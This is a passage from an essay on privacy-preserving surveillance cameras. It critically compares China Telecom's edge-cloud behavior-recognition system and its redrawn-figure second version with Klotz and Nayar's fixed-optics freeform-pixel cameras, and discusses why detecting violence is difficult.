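China Telecom's AI institute took the opposite approach and kept an ordinary camera. Song, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Behavior Recognition System via Edge-Cloud Collaboration*, installed a first version in a public restroom. The system adds calculated noise to draw the AI model's attention away from faces and bodies, converts the picture to abstract numbers, and sends those to a server that issues text alerts about smoking or falls. The researchers say the picture cannot be reconstructed, and note that the managers' dashboard contains no video. But the lack of video on the dashboard doesn't show whether someone could recover the picture from the numbers. The researchers leave stronger formal guarantees to future work.

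The second version, which Song, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report*, works as follows:

1. The camera takes a full picture, and software finds and tracks each person in it.
2. The software records the positions of each person's joints.
3. It erases the pixels that show people, leaving the background.
4. It draws a simple figure in each person's place and encodes the result as a list of numbers.
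5. The camera sends the background, the joint positions and the encoded picture to a server, where a generative model redraws the scene.

The technical report calls the original images "mathematically unreconstructable", but it contains no proof, no reconstruction test and no measurement of how often the software misses someone. The claim is right in one sense, because if the software blanks every pixel of a person and calculates everything else from what remains, nobody can work backwards to that person's exact appearance. But anyone the software misses, or their reflection in a mirror, would go to the server in the background picture. The abstract also lists random noise as a protection, but none of the equations for the camera's outputs includes it.

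Erasing someone's appearance may not make them anonymous either. Vimalkanth and Mitra identified people 72.6% of the time from their estimated gaze direction, which is just three numbers per frame. Joint positions contain many more numbers and reveal a person's build and the way they walk.

The full picture also exists in the camera before the erasure, so the guarantee depends on the software, as it does when a program erases sound inside a TEE. The two versions show how quickly a limit on what the camera reports can be loosened. The January system reported only text. By March, the designers had decided that managers could not settle disputes from text alone, so the new design also sends the background and lets managers watch redrawn figures. The reason is sensible, but people who had accepted text alerts would now be under a camera that shows managers their movements, including any shove.

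### What an update cannot restore

Fixed optics are the best answer to the claim about updates, because new software cannot recover light that never reached the sensor. In *Minimalist Vision with Freeform Pixels*, Klotz and Nayar (2025) built a camera that can monitor a room with eight light detectors, each behind a printed mask. Each detector outputs one number, the total light that passes through its mask. Two such detectors counted up to eight people about as accurately as an ordinary camera with 4,096 pixels.

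Klotz and Nayar also simulated what was in effect a hostile update. They kept 16 masks designed for counting people and retrained only the software to recognise 100 individuals whose faces filled the view. The retrained software was right 2.0% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. They don't claim that this guarantees privacy, and the test used single images, not video, but it is direct evidence that the optics limit what later software can do.

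This works only if the optics are physically fixed. Klotz and Nayar note that an electronic mask would let software change the camera's function. *Phase-multiplexed optical computing* (2025) describes a diffractive processor that switches tasks when its illumination changes, so even printed layers may not be limited to one task. An owner could also slide out a printed mask or mount a second camera beside the first. An inspector would still have to visit, but checking printed film against a published drawing would be much easier than checking a chip.

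### Why violence is a hard target

Because the optics are fixed, designers have to know in advance what the sensor should detect, much as a preloaded warhead detector needs an expected image. The digits used in training varied by only about 10% in size and 10 degrees in rotation, whereas people in a square appear at any distance and angle, partly hidden behind each other, in sun, rain and darkness.

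Shape alone also cannot identify a fight, because a punch and a wave can look the same in one frame. Passive layers have no memory, so they cannot compare frames. Software behind them could, but only if the optics let through enough detail about how people move, and that detail may also help to identify those people. Klotz and Nayar expect the advantage of their method to shrink as tasks become more complex, until the camera needs about as many detectors as an ordinary one has pixels.

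Training is another difficulty, because fitting the masks to each place required ordinary video, an hour of it for the room and a day for a road. A city might therefore have to film the square normally before installing a camera that removes detail. If the camera later mistook dancing for fighting, the city could retrain the software, but it would have to replace the optics if they had removed the detail needed to tell the two apart.
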